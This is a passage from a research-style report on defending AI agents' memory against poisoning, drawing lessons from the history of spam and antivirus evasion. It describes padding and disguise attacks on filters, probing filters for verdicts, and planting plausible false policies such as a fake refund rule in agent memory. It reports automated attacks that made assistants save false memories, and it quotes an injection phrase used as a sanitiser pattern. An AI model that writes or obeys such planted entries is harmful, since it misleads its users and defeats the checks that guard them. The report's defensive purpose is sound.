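If nearly all writes are legitimate, a screen's everyday effect is mostly on legitimate writes. Bhowmik measured this effect on LoCoMo, a set of long conversations with questions about what the speakers said. The tests used the first 150 turns of five conversations and 255 questions, 55 of which had no answer in the text. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite extracted the memories, answered the questions and ran the screens. Bhowmik tested four defences separately and together, three times each. Nobody had planted anything in the conversations, so every removal was a false alarm.

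| Defence | What it does | Removed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | Blocks turns that match eight patterns of injection phrases | 0 of 2,250 turns | +0.7 points |
| Provenance check | Blocks turns that did not come from the user | 0 of 2,250 turns | +0.8 points |
| Anomaly detection | Asks the model whether each turn is suspicious | 9 of 2,250 turns (0.4%) | +4.7 points |
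| Retrieval screen | Asks the model whether to trust each retrieved memory | 169 of 7,650 memories (2.2%) | +0.6 points |
| All four | | 0.4% of turns, 1.3% of memories | +4.7 points |

We can infer little about false alarms from the two zeros. LoCoMo doesn't record where a turn came from, so the provenance check treated everything as the user's own words and could not block anything. The sanitiser matched phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", which friends rarely use in conversation.

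Anomaly detection blocked the same three turns in every run, so the evidence amounts to 3 false alarms in 750 turns, or 0.4%. The actual false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.2%. At 0.4%, if 1 in 10,000 writes were poisoned, only 2.4% of the writes a screen blocked would be poisoned, even if it caught every attack. Bhowmik did not test how many attacks anomaly detection would catch.

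The retrieval screen removed few memories but affected many questions. The agent retrieved ten memories per question, and the screen dropped at least one for 14.9% of questions. It judged a memory afresh each time the search returned it, so it dropped each removed memory 2.4 times on average. An outside annotator labelled 50 of these drops without knowing how they had affected the answers, and Bhowmik settled four cases that the annotator found unclear. Only 2 of the 50 drops had any justification in the memory's content. Still, no defence detectably reduced accuracy.

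The audit shows how 48 of 50 drops could be unjustified without visibly affecting accuracy. Of the 48, 22 removed a memory unrelated to the question. The other 26 removed a relevant one, but only 3 of those caused the agent to miss a question it had answered correctly without the screen. In the other 23 cases, either the remaining memories were enough or the agent would have been wrong without the screen too. If 3 in 50 is typical of all 169 drops, the screen spoiled about 10 of 765 answers, a little over 1%. The study could not have detected a loss that small, because the 95% interval for the retrieval screen's effect on accuracy ran from −2.6 to +3.8 points.

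The apparent gain of 4.7 points from anomaly detection is no more reliable. Blocking one turn changes what the agent extracts from later turns, so Bhowmik was comparing two different memories. Two defences never removed anything, yet accuracy in one conversation changed by 6 points under one and 9 under the other. An earlier version of the study reported that the retrieval screen reduced accuracy by 4.4 points. About two-thirds of that drop came from running the screened and unscreened agents on different models.

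Everyday conversation is probably an easy case for a screen. A work inbox is harder because it contains legitimate messages that look much more like poison, such as those that announce new bank details or ask the reader to follow a new procedure from now on. A false alarm also does more harm when the agent has no other information to use. An agent can often manage without one memory out of ten, but it may have to give up if it loses the output of the tool it just called. Bhowmik cites a result from AgentDojo, a set of tests for prompt injection, in which a detector's false positives cut GPT-4o's success on ordinary tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%.

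### Setting the threshold by cost

The costs of the two kinds of error determine how suspicious an entry has to look before a screen should block it. Let q be the probability that a particular entry is poisoned, given everything the screen has to go on. Let B be the cost of blocking a legitimate entry and M the cost of storing a poisoned one. Blocking then has an expected cost of (1 − q) × B, and storing has an expected cost of q × M. Blocking is cheaper when

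q > B / (B + M)

If missing a poisoned entry does 99 times as much harm as blocking a legitimate one, for example, the screen should block any entry with more than a 1% chance of being poisoned.

The base rate affects this decision through q. Blocking does less expected harm than allowing the write when the evidence multiplies the odds of poison by more than ((1 − p) / p) × (B / M). At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, if a miss and a false block are equally harmful, the evidence would have to multiply the odds by 9,999. PromptArmor's flag multiplies them by 68, so blocking on its verdict is worthwhile only if a miss does at least 148 times as much harm as a false block. This ratio equals the number of false alarms per attack caught in the worked example, because the harm each catch prevents has to outweigh the harm from the false blocks that come with it.

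M is an average over all stored poison, much of which never influences a later session. In MPBench, a stored false fact influenced the later session 42% of the time on HERMES and 6% of the time on OpenClaw. The damage from an entry that does influence a later session would therefore have to be about 350 times the harm from a false block on HERMES, and about 2,500 times on OpenClaw. The damage from a redirected company payment easily exceeds both thresholds, but the damage from a slight bias towards one brand of invoicing software may not.

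A single threshold for all memory writes is therefore a poor choice. When missing a poisoned entry of some type does more than 9,999 times as much harm as a false block, the formula favours blocking every entry of that type unless something shows it to be safe. A supplier's new bank account number is a plausible example, and an agent should not store one from a stranger just because a screen found nothing wrong with the message. AM-Sentry's middle policy varies with the type of entry, but it gives all facts, including account numbers, a danger score of zero.

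A third option is to hold an entry for review. This is better than blocking only if checking an entry is less trouble than losing a legitimate one, which is unlikely for a minor preference that the user could mention again.

These quantities are hard to estimate. For the formula to work, q must be a calibrated probability, meaning that about 1% of the entries given a 1% chance of being poisoned are in fact poisoned. Language models asked for a trust score don't reliably produce calibrated probabilities, as shown by the gate that gave every accepted entry a perfect score. Developers can estimate M from the actions an agent can take. B is harder to estimate because false blocks leave little trace.

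### Mistakes that nobody notices

Email providers made false positives less harmful by putting suspected spam in a folder instead of deleting it. Someone expecting a message can look there, and moving it back to the inbox also gives the provider a corrected label. If the recipient never looks, the sender may write again or call.

A blocked memory write usually has none of these safeguards. The user doesn't know that the agent was about to store anything. When the agent later fails to mention a deadline or a preference, it seems to have forgotten, and the user has no reason to suspect the screen. Microsoft advises people to review what their assistant has saved and delete anything suspicious. That can expose poisoned memories that got through, but not legitimate ones that the screen blocked, because those were never saved.

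A developer could imitate the spam folder by keeping refused entries in quarantine, as OWASP's tool can, but it would be hard to get anyone to look at them, because people check their spam when they are waiting for a particular message and don't wait for memories in the same way. Screening at retrieval is easier to undo than screening before storage, since the entry stays in the store and the developer can correct the screen later. A turn blocked before storage never reaches the step that extracts memories. In one of Bhowmik's conversations, after anomaly detection blocked a single turn, only 31% of the agent's answers matched the unscreened agent's word for word.

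A false positive rate can also mislead because it counts every mistake equally. On 21 April 2010 McAfee released an update that mistook svchost.exe, a core Windows file, for a virus. The scanner quarantined the file, and computers running Windows XP began restarting repeatedly (Microsoft, 2010). *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), a notice from the US government's computer emergency team, US-CERT, classed the effect as a denial of service, a term normally used for attacks that put a system out of action. According to eWEEK's *McAfee AV Update Issue Should Make Businesses Consider Controlled Approach*, McAfee said that the error affected 0.5% of its corporate customers. Those affected included police forces, hospitals and universities.

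McAfee said in eWEEK's *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines* that the update had passed its quality tests. One wrong verdict hardly changes the false positive rate across all the files on a computer. But this one was on an essential file, and every affected machine received it at once.

Screening models can repeat a mistake in the same way. Bhowmik's anomaly detector blocked the same three turns every time, and a provider that updates a screening model changes its verdicts for all customers at once. If the new version wrongly blocks a common way of recording allergies or payment terms, every agent that uses the model will stop storing records written that way. A refused memory won't usually crash a computer, so the immediate damage is likely to be smaller than that from McAfee's faulty update. But it may last much longer, because missing memories are harder to notice.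 McAfee's customers could see that something had broken, and the company issued a corrected update.

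## Disguising malicious text as ordinary text

A screen's detection rate holds only while attackers keep writing the same way. Spammers began rewriting their messages once filters started scoring the text, and which rewrites could work depended on how the filters calculated their scores.

### How a Bayesian filter combines words

*A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) described a statistical filter that inspired several others. Graham had first spent six months writing rules by hand. A rule that flagged every message containing the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection, with a 1.2% false positive rate. But the last few percent of spam proved hard to catch, and stricter rules flagged more legitimate mail. The new filter replaced handwritten rules with counts of how often each word appeared in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones.

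Dividing a word's frequency in spam by its frequency in legitimate mail gives its likelihood ratio. In an example from Graham (2002), in *Will Filters Kill Spam?*, the word "cash" appears in 200 of 1,000 spam messages (20%) and 3 of 500 legitimate ones (0.6%), so its ratio is about 33. The filter multiplies the ratios of the words in a message:

odds of spam = starting odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

This is Bayes' rule in its odds form, applied once per word. It treats each word as separate evidence, although words such as "mortgage" and "rate" tend to occur together. Graham's version starts from even odds and uses only the fifteen words whose spam probabilities are furthest from 0.5. It also doubles each word's count in legitimate mail to reduce false positives. It flags a message when the probability of spam exceeds 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. On Graham's own mail, it missed fewer than 5 spam messages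 in 1,000 and flagged no legitimate mail.

Suppose a message contains two suspicious words, one 20 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail and the other 10 times as common. The odds of spam are 200 to 1, far above the threshold. The spammer then adds three words that are each three times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. Each divides the odds by 3, lowering them to about 7.4 to 1 (200 / 27), so the message passes with both suspicious words still in it.

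Neutral words have a ratio of 1, so the odds stay the same however many the spammer adds. But a single strongly innocent word can be enough to get spam past the filter. "Perl", the name of a programming language, had a spam probability of 0.01 in Graham's mail, so it would divide the odds by 99. One spam message reached Graham's inbox because it happened to mention several programming languages and a friend's surname. Graham thought spammers couldn't do this deliberately, because the most innocent words differ from one recipient to the next.

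### Misspellings and hidden markup

The simplest disguise alters suspicious words so that the filter doesn't match them. By 2002 spammers were replacing letters with digits, splitting words with spaces and inserting invisible HTML comments inside them. Graham expected these tricks to fail because a program can delete the comments before it counts words, and misspellings soon turn up in the spam that the filter learns from. Ordinary correspondents almost never write those misspellings, so they become stronger evidence of spam than the correct spellings.

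Spammers kept adding tricks for some time anyway. Geoff Hulten of Microsoft gave a talk based on mail that Hotmail volunteers had classified by hand. Notes from the talk on an Apache wiki record an increase from 1.33 tricks in 2003 to 1.73 in 2004, apparently per message. In *Novelty, Trends and Questions*, John Graham-Cumming (2004) reported that spam was getting simpler, as predicted the year before, but more slowly than expected.

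Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010) found in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* that HTML disguises became common in 2003 and then slowly declined. They linked the decline to new rules in SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, but those rules came out in June 2004, after the decline had begun at the end of 2003. The rules may have sustained the decline, but something else must have started it, perhaps other filters.

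### Did added words work?

Spammers who pad a message leave the suspicious words in place and add ordinary ones to outweigh them. In the mid-2000s, companies that sold spam filters disagreed about whether this worked. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, noticed that each company's opinion matched the type of filter it sold. Postini and Cloudmark, whose filters were not Bayesian, warned that padding defeated Bayesian ones, while Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, called the trick nearly useless.

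Random words performed badly in Graham-Cumming's own test, where only 0.04% of the padded messages got through. Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, reported better results in 2004 with a better choice of words. They took a short advertisement for anti-spyware software that both of their test filters recognised, and made 1,000 variants for each amount of padding. Some variants used words from a dictionary, others words from a list of common English ones. SpamBayes, which sorts mail into spam, legitimate and unsure, gave these verdicts:

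| Words added | Source of words | Spam | Unsure | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Dictionary | 484 | 516 | 0 |
| 50 | Common words | 16 | 984 | 0 |
| 100 | Dictionary | 22 | 978 | 0 |
| 100 | Common words | 0 | 57 | 943 |
| 200 | Dictionary | 0 | 731 | 269 |
| 200 | Common words | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

Training SpamBayes on the original advertisement helped only a little. With 100 common words added, 735 variants still passed as legitimate. The other filter, CRM114, missed none of the variants, regardless of the padding.

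Graham-Cumming says that adding 50 common words to a spam message is enough to get it past SpamBayes, but he counts a verdict of "unsure" as a pass. Whether an "unsure" message gets through depends on where the user's mail program puts it. The result at 100 words does not depend on this. However, every variant came from one advertisement, so the 1,000 verdicts in each row amount to a single test case.

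Critics also objected that the test messages had almost no headers, the lines that record a message's sender and route. Bayesian filters score headers too, and spammers often left signs of spam in them. In the invented example, a spammer would have needed nearly three more innocent words to cancel a header that multiplied the odds of spam by 20. Real spammers therefore probably needed more padding than the experiment suggests.

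Graham-Cumming concluded that attacks that pad spam with extra words were real but either impractical or possible to defeat. Random words were ineffective, but carefully chosen ones sometimes worked. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek had found in 2005 that even adding common words did not get spam past their filter, but adding words more typical of legitimate mail than of spam did.

Another drawback of padding is that a block of unrelated words is itself a sign of spam. In *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters*, Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues instead replaced suspicious words with less suspicious synonyms. They tested 100 spam messages from May 2007, keeping only the subject line from the headers. At the most aggressive setting, which also swapped some letters for similar characters, the DSPAM filter missed 56 messages, up from 25. SpamAssassin missed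 32, up from 25, and Gmail missed 23, up from 15.

DSPAM depended mostly on the words. SpamAssassin also looked up the links in each message, which rewording didn't change. A single link to a known spam site could score more than 10 points, and 5 were enough to flag the message. Rewording did affect SpamAssassin's Bayesian component, which gave its highest spam score to 30% of the original messages but only 2% of the reworded ones.

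Changing the words therefore worked best against filters that relied almost entirely on wording. Bhowmik's retrieval screen has the same weakness, because it has no equivalent of a header or a blocklisted link to outweigh well-chosen wording.

### Text in images and bare links

Spammers could also move their words out of the text and into an embedded picture. This was the first trick in the catalogue that Graham-Cumming began in January 2003. Spammers initially hosted the pictures on remote websites, then attached them to the emails when mail programs began blocking remote images by default. According to figures from the security company IronPort, cited in *The rise and rise of image-based spam* (Graham-Cumming, 2006), image spam grew from 1% of all spam in June 2005 to 16% a year later.

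In 2006, spammers and filter developers responded to each other's changes within months. Developers released plug-ins that let SpamAssassin read text in pictures. Spammers then cut the pictures into random rectangles and drew lines across the words. In August they began sending animations that surrounded the real message with decoy frames lasting a fraction of a second, but a filter could find the real frame by checking which one stayed on screen longest. Some spammers tried fonts that software could hardly read, but recipients had the same trouble and the tactic died out.

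Filters could sometimes catch spam images without reading the text in them, because vendors also checked an image's colour palette, its compression and whether it was animated. Graham-Cumming warned that filters could catch spammers by the disguise itself, as they had already done with disguised text.

According to IBM, more than 40% of spam carried an image in the winter of 2006–07, and almost none did by the summer. Redmond Channel Partner's *Image Attachments for Spam Decline* (2007) uses IronPort's figures to report that the share fell from 33% to about 20% in two months. Image spam returned briefly, reaching 13.5% of spam in October 2008 and 13% in April 2009.

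These peaks may be too high. In *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years*, Wang, Irani and Pu examined 5.1 million spam messages from 1998 to 2013 and never found images in more than 5% of them. Their archive came from one collector's decoy addresses, so it may have missed the largest image campaigns. IBM and IronPort agree that image spam fell steeply in the first half of 2007, so the timing of the fall is more reliable than the size of the peak.

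Graham predicted in 2002 that filtering would eventually reduce spam to a line of bland text and a link. The prediction was partly right. Wang and colleagues found that more than 80% of spam in the first half of 2013 was simple text. They also found that the share of spam containing links fell until 2011 and then rose sharply, and they suggest that link shorteners, which hide the real address, may explain the rise.

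Graham also expected such a bland message to persuade fewer people. Spammers avoided this problem by imitating mail that is normally short. Kaspersky's review of 2006 describes spam posing as personal correspondence, and account information was the most common spam topic at the end of the period that Wang and colleagues studied. Many of those messages imitated social network notices telling the recipient to confirm a registration or reset a password, and genuine notices of this kind are also a few plain words and a link.

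### Why detected disguises tend to disappear

A likelihood ratio compares how often a feature appears in spam with how often it appears in legitimate mail, so a disguise that ordinary senders never use becomes strong evidence of spam once enough spammers adopt it. Spammers can safely use only features that legitimate mail shares, so those who respond to filters should end up sending messages that look more like legitimate mail.

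Guerra and colleagues provide the best evidence that spammers did respond. They ran 2.2 million spam messages, collected between 1998 and 2010, through six releases of SpamAssassin. For each trick, they compared how common it was before and after the release that first detected it. Most became rarer. Subject lines in capitals fell from 13% of spam to 1%, and badly forged Outlook message identifiers fell from 23% to 1%.

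Some tricks stayed in use or even spread after filters began detecting them. Illegal characters in the subject line rose from 1% to 5% after SpamAssassin began checking for them. Many spammers seem never to have adapted. About 41% of the messages belonged to a group that even SpamAssassin's 2002 release caught more often than not. Guerra and colleagues suggest that some senders relied on old bulk-mail software or still believed the old tricks worked.

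In *Spam Construction Trends*, Irwin and Friedman classified 51% of the traits that SpamAssassin tests for as extinct in their collection and 31% as persistent. In an earlier study, Calton Pu and Steve Webb had put the share of extinct traits at 48%. But Irwin and Friedman also counted traits as extinct if they had hardly ever appeared, so their figure overstates how many tricks spammers abandoned.

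Neither study measured whether the surviving spam resembled legitimate mail more closely. The conclusion that it did rests on the arithmetic and on examples such as the fake account notices, and it applies only to attackers who adapt. Those attackers matter most for memory screening, because one successful entry can justify a lot of rewriting.

### A payload that needs no disguise

Spam can never look completely ordinary, because it has to sell something. Graham was confident in content filters because spammers could get around any other barrier but still had to deliver their message. A strong-signal attack on agent memory is similarly hard to disguise, because it must contain a command, and a command to remember something looks odd in the middle of a web page.

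A weak-signal attack doesn't have this problem. Suppose an attacker wants a shop's customer-service agent to pay out false refunds, and plants the sentence "Refunds under £500 no longer need a manager's approval." This false statement is the whole payload, and shops often announce policies like it, so it needs no misspelling, padding or picture to look legitimate. If its words are as common in genuine policies as in planted ones, every likelihood ratio is 1, and the odds that the sentence was planted stay at the base rate.

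Spam also has to persuade a person, and Graham put the response rate as low as 15 per million, but an agent may simply treat a stored policy as true. Avoiding commands roughly halves attackers' success rate on HERMES, but a spammer probably loses more by leaving out the sales pitch.

Graham's point about personal vocabulary partly applies to agent memory. A false policy is convincing only if it fits the organisation, and a refund rule would look strange in the memory of an agent that books hospital appointments. This limits an attacker who sends the same text to thousands of strangers, but someone targeting a single company can often learn its products, job titles and suppliers from its website.

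### Language models as spam filters

One objection is that the history of spam disguises is a poor guide to language models that screen agent memory, because the old disguises exploited filters that counted words without understanding them. A capable model can read "m0rtgage" as "mortgage", recognise that a block of random words is irrelevant and identify a sales pitch in any wording.

Two studies from 2025 found that superficial changes to a text could make small language models misclassify it. In *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, Tang and Li (2025) trained GPT-2 and BERT to recognise spam. They then added words typical of legitimate mail to spam messages, choosing the words by attacking a different, much simpler classifier. Both models missed 100% of the spam when the words came at the start of a message, about 27–53% when they came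 after the first sentence, and 1–12% when they came at the end. Arranging the words into a sentence gave similar results.

Tang and Li attribute the pattern to the influence of early text on how a model processes the rest. A simpler explanation is that the models received only the first 32 tokens of each message, roughly two dozen words. Text added at the start could have filled most or all of that space, leaving little or no room for the spam, while text added at the end of a longer message would never have reached the model. The 100% figure may therefore show only that a model can't classify text it doesn't receive. Any memory screen that truncates long documents has the same weakness.

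They also found that BERT models trained on business email flagged about 80% of legitimate text messages as spam. The models had apparently learned what one collection of email looked like rather than what makes a message spam.

*A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) describes attacks on six neural filters, including DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Deleting or masking the words most typical of spam, about 3% of the text, cut the accuracy of four of the other filters from over 98% to between 55% and 89%. Replacing those words with synonyms left their accuracy above 96%, partly because many of the words had no synonym. DistilBERT's accuracy also fell sharply when words were removed. A spammer who deleted the typical spam words would lose much of the sales pitch, but someone writing a false refund policy doesn't need them.

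These models are years old and much smaller than current ones, so neither study refutes the claim about understanding. Current models probably defeat most misspellings and padding, but they may also follow instructions in the text they screen, which word-counting filters never did. The GhostWriter tests are a better guide to what understanding can achieve. In those tests, a newer model still missed nearly all the descriptive messages when it screened only for injections.

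### What no reader can learn from the text

Understanding text helps a language model catch a disguised command because the model can recover the meaning that the disguise hides. Once it has worked out that a misspelled or oddly encoded passage tells the agent to forward invoices, it can flag the order as one a stranger shouldn't give. A plausible falsehood has no hidden meaning to recover. A model can work out what a stated refund policy would allow, but it can't tell from the text whether the shop adopted that policy, and neither could a person reading the same sentence.

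In the extreme case, attackers write false entries that match genuine ones in subject, style and detail. Any screen that reads only the text must then flag both at the same rate, because the two kinds of text don't differ. If it catches 40% of the false entries, it also blocks 40% of the genuine ones, and a more capable model can't improve on that.

Real attackers don't match legitimate text so exactly. They care far more about payments and permissions than about lunch preferences, so the subject of an entry is some evidence of whether it is malicious. An implausible detail, such as a refund limit higher than the price of anything the shop sells, is also evidence. A model can also reject a statement that contradicts public knowledge. But agents keep memories mainly to record private or recent facts that the model couldn't already know, and a false statement about those may not contradict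 anything the model learned in training.

A model can judge from the text what would happen if an entry were false, as AM-Sentry's strictest policy requires. But this test gives the same result for the genuine refund announcement and a fake one, so a screen that relies on potential harm alone will block both. To block only the fake, the screen needs evidence from outside the entry, such as the shop's own policy file or confirmation from the manager.

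## Testing an attack against the filter before using it

A spammer who can send test messages and learn which ones the filter blocks can search systematically for words the filter treats as innocent, instead of guessing. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) measured how much this feedback helps the spammer.

### What a spammer gains from verdicts

Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail volunteers had labelled as spam or legitimate. They tested the filters on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first week of May 2004. Both filters scored headers as well as words, so the main objection to Wittel and Wu's experiment doesn't apply here.

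Each filter adds up the weights of all the words in a message and flags the message if the total passes a threshold. In the naive Bayes filter, a word's weight is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, so adding weights is equivalent to multiplying ratios, as Graham's filter did. The maximum entropy filter, which adjusts all its weights together to best fit the labels, missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes.

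The table gives the number of words a spammer must add to get half of the blocked spam through. Lowd and Meek set both filters to flag 10% of legitimate mail, an unusually high rate that they blamed partly on volunteers who had mislabelled messages. When they briefly tried 5%, the filters were easier to beat, so a provider with a realistic setting would probably have done worse than the table suggests.

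| How the spammer chooses words | Test messages sent | Words needed: naive Bayes | Words needed: maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | None | Backfires | Backfires |
| The most common English words | None | 898–1,920 | 845–2,110 |
| Words far more common in ordinary text than in spam | None | 112–257 | 149–735 |
| The first innocent words that testing finds | 3,083 and 4,262 | 59 | 20 |
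| The most innocent words that testing finds | 61,982 and 68,987 | 29 | 9 |

Adding random dictionary words to a message made it look more like spam. By 2004 most email was spam, and so much of it contained random words that an arbitrary dictionary word was more typical of spam than of legitimate mail.

Getting half of the blocked spam past either filter took 150 well-chosen words without feedback from the filter and 30 with it. The real gap was probably wider, because a spammer without feedback would have had trouble choosing the best source of words. Lowd and Meek drew words from news articles, written English, spoken English and online discussions. Words from news articles worked best against naive Bayes, where 112 were enough, and worst against maximum entropy, where it took 735.

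To find innocent words by testing, the simulated spammer started with one message that passed the filter and one that didn't, then changed one word at a time until the verdict flipped. The resulting message was so close to the threshold that adding a single word could change the verdict, showing that the word was innocent.

The maximum entropy filter was the harder of the two to beat without feedback, but the easier once a spammer could test messages against it. It gave a few words very large weights, and adding the single most innocent word took a typical blocked message 63% of the way to passing. A spammer was unlikely to guess such words but could find them by testing. Lowd and Meek trained another version with smaller weights, which forced the spammer to add 60–100% more words. They expected shrinking the weights further to make the filter less accurate on ordinary mail.

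They calculated the numbers in the table from the filters' weights. They also padded actual spam, adding words from the tested lists to each message one at a time until it passed the filter or had 100 extra words. The amount of spam blocked fell by 63–87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for maximum entropy.

Retraining on examples of the padded spam restored both filters to roughly their original accuracy. Lowd and Meek called frequent retraining the only effective remedy they knew of. The spammer in this test used words found by probing the filters before they were retrained. Retraining can make a known word list useless, but a spammer who still has access to the filter's verdicts can search for a new one.

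### How spammers learned the verdicts

The simplest way to get feedback was to send mail to an account the spammer controlled. Graham-Cumming demonstrated this in 2004 on POPFile, a filter he had written. According to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), he sent himself the same message 10,000 times with different random words in each copy. Whenever one got through, he used it to train a second, "evil" filter that helped pick better words. Atwood wrote in *POPFile vs. POPFile* that the evil filter beat the good one, as long as the spammer learned which messages had passed.

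A test account is more useful when its filter gives the same verdicts as the victim's. Tim Peters, a programmer who worked on SpamBayes, pointed out that a spammer facing a personal filter must work out which words look innocent to that one recipient (quoted in Becker (2004), in *spam classification breaker*). That could take thousands of messages to a single person. A large email provider may instead apply one filter to everybody, as Lowd and Meek did because individual volunteers had labelled too few messages. A spammer can then open an account with the same provider and learn how the filter would treat a message sent to millions of other users. The operators of Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam in the late 2000s, kept special accounts for checking that new message templates got past filters.

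Spammers used remote images to get feedback from other people's inboxes. A spammer put a picture on a web server and linked to it from each message with a slightly different web address. When a recipient opened the message, the mail program fetched the picture, and the spammer could see from the server's log who had opened it. In 2004 Graham-Cumming described a variant that used a silent background sound instead of a picture. He advised companies to choose spam filters that disabled such trackers, even in quarantined mail.

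Email companies closed this channel when they stopped loading remote pictures automatically. InternetNews' *Hotmail Targets Web Beacons* reports that Yahoo and Hotmail introduced blocking while Microsoft was testing it in a new version of Outlook. Some marketers objected because messages with pictures drew nearly twice the response of plain text. A 2004 update to Windows XP extended blocking to Outlook Express for mail from anyone outside the user's address book.

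Microsoft mainly wanted to stop spammers from confirming that an address was in use. Its *10 tips on how to help reduce spam* warns that spammers can sell confirmed addresses. Atwood instead welcomed the change because it would deprive spammers of the feedback they needed to beat filters. Spammers could still get some of that feedback by sending mail to their own accounts.

### Private scanners for malware

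Malware authors had even better access to verdicts, because they could run the antivirus software themselves. If the software flags a program, its author can change the packaging and scan it again until it passes. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* calls this repackaging "crypting" and describes how criminals combine it with counter-antivirus services, which check a file against antivirus products.

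Legitimate websites also scan uploaded files with antivirus software, but they share information about those files with antivirus companies, so an author who tests new malware there may help the companies detect it. Counter-antivirus services sell the same scans without that risk.

Scan4you was one of the largest counter antivirus services. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service "Scan4you" Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*, it operated from at least 2009 until 2016 and had thousands of users at its height. It charged a fee, accepted anonymous uploads and promised not to share information about them with the antivirus industry. It also let other programs submit files automatically. The developer of Citadel, a kit for building malware, used this to build scanning into the kit, so its users could test a file without visiting Scan4you's website.

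Citadel infected more than 11 million computers and caused over $500 million in fraud losses. Another customer used Scan4you to test malware that later stole about 40 million payment card numbers from a retailer's shops. A jury convicted Scan4you's operator, Ruslans Bondars, in May 2018. That September, the court found a total loss of $20.5 billion and sentenced him to 14 years. These figures don't measure how much the scanning contributed, since some of the malware might have succeeded without it. Criminals paid for Scan4you's verdicts for at least seven years, which is better evidence that the verdicts were valuable.

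The trade continued after the prosecution. On 27 May 2025 American, Dutch and Finnish authorities seized four domains and a server belonging to a group that sold crypting and counter-antivirus services. Investigators had made undercover purchases and linked the services to known ransomware groups. *AVCheck website used as an anti-malware detection tool deactivated*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), identifies one of the sites as AVCheck and cites a Dutch police statement that it was among the counter-antivirus services criminals used most worldwide. Investigators also connected AVCheck's administrators to two crypting services, so the same people may have sold both the tools for disguising malware and the means of testing them.

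### Automated rehearsal against agents with memory

Attackers can automate the same cycle of testing and revision against a language model. In May 2026, Pulipaka and colleagues ran an automated search for attacks that would make assistants save false memories about their users. The search had no access to the assistants' internal workings, only to whether they had saved the intended entry. It looked for a single attack that would work across many documents and false memories.

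The researchers then tested four protective prompts. The most elaborate, generated by another automated search, instructed the assistant to save something only when the user's own message asked for it. They also repeated the attack search with access to the protected setup, so that the attack could adapt to it. The table shows how often each assistant saved the false memory when the attack was meant to change its beliefs or behaviour in conversation.

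| Model | Simple attack, no defence | Optimised attack, no defence | Optimised attack, protective prompt | Adapted attack, protective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0% | 99.4% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 99.8% | 1.2% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 64.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.4% | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 62.8% | 95.0% | 6.2% | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0% | 96.2% | 0.4% | 25.2% |

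The rise from 4.2% to 99.8% on GPT-5.5 shows how misleading a test with one unrefined attack can be. The search may not account for all of it, though, because the simple attack came from earlier research and used a different approach. The last two columns measure adaptation more cleanly. On Kimi, the adapted attack succeeded ten times as often as the original, even though the researchers had developed the protective prompt partly on the previous version of Kimi.

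With the same prompt, the adapted attack's success rate stayed at zero on Claude and Gemini. This is encouraging, but it comes from one adapted attack, and the search did not always find the strongest one. With a simpler protective prompt on Claude, for example, the adapted attack succeeded 6.6% of the time, compared with 21.0% for the original. Another defence combined that simpler prompt with markers showing which text came from an untrusted document. Against this defence, the adapted attack succeeded 3.0% of the time on Kimi but 56.4% on DeepSeek. For every model except DeepSeek, at least one of the four defences kept the adapted attack's success rate to about 3% or less, so developers would need to test defences on the model they use.

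The protective prompts rarely interfered when users directly asked an assistant to remember something. But the elaborate prompt forbids saving anything from a document unless the user asks, which would defeat the purpose of an agent meant to pick up useful facts as it works. That prompt also instructs the assistant's own model rather than a separate screening model.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested separate detectors. The best was Gemma-4-26B, an open-weight model that scanned documents before the assistant read them. It detected at least 99.9% of the planted instructions and raised no false alarms. Smaller models did worse, and the weakest caught only 67.5% on a multilingual set. All the attacks in this test came from 20 fixed templates. The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of an attack in a model's internal activity. The best probe ranked a random poisoned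 document above a random clean one 94.7–99.0% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers report no results for the scanner or the probes against attacks adapted to evade them, so these rates are comparable with the fourth column of the table, not the fifth.

Attacks tested on copies of the assistants also worked on the real products. The researchers built test versions that imitated how the commercial assistants handle documents and memory. They then took some of the attacks that had worked on the test versions and tried them by hand on the public websites. The attacks succeeded in 24 of 25 cases on ChatGPT, 24 of 25 on Claude and 22 of 25 on Kimi.

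In October 2025 a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported that attacks tailored to 12 other published defences also defeated most of them.

### A contest with live feedback

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which hundreds of people tested attacks against working defences. The contest simulated an assistant that answers questions about a user's email. Contestants wrote emails intended to make the assistant send a message without the user's permission. To succeed, an email had to appear in the assistant's search results, evade the defence and trigger the email tool with the right recipient and content.

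There were four scenarios, which varied in how many emails the assistant read and how it found them, and two models, Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini. Some versions used spotlighting, which marks email text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's request. Others used one of three detectors:

- Prompt Shield, a text classifier from Microsoft.
- A language model prompted to judge whether an email contained an injection.
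- TaskTracker, which compares a model's internal activity before and after it reads an email to see whether its task has changed.

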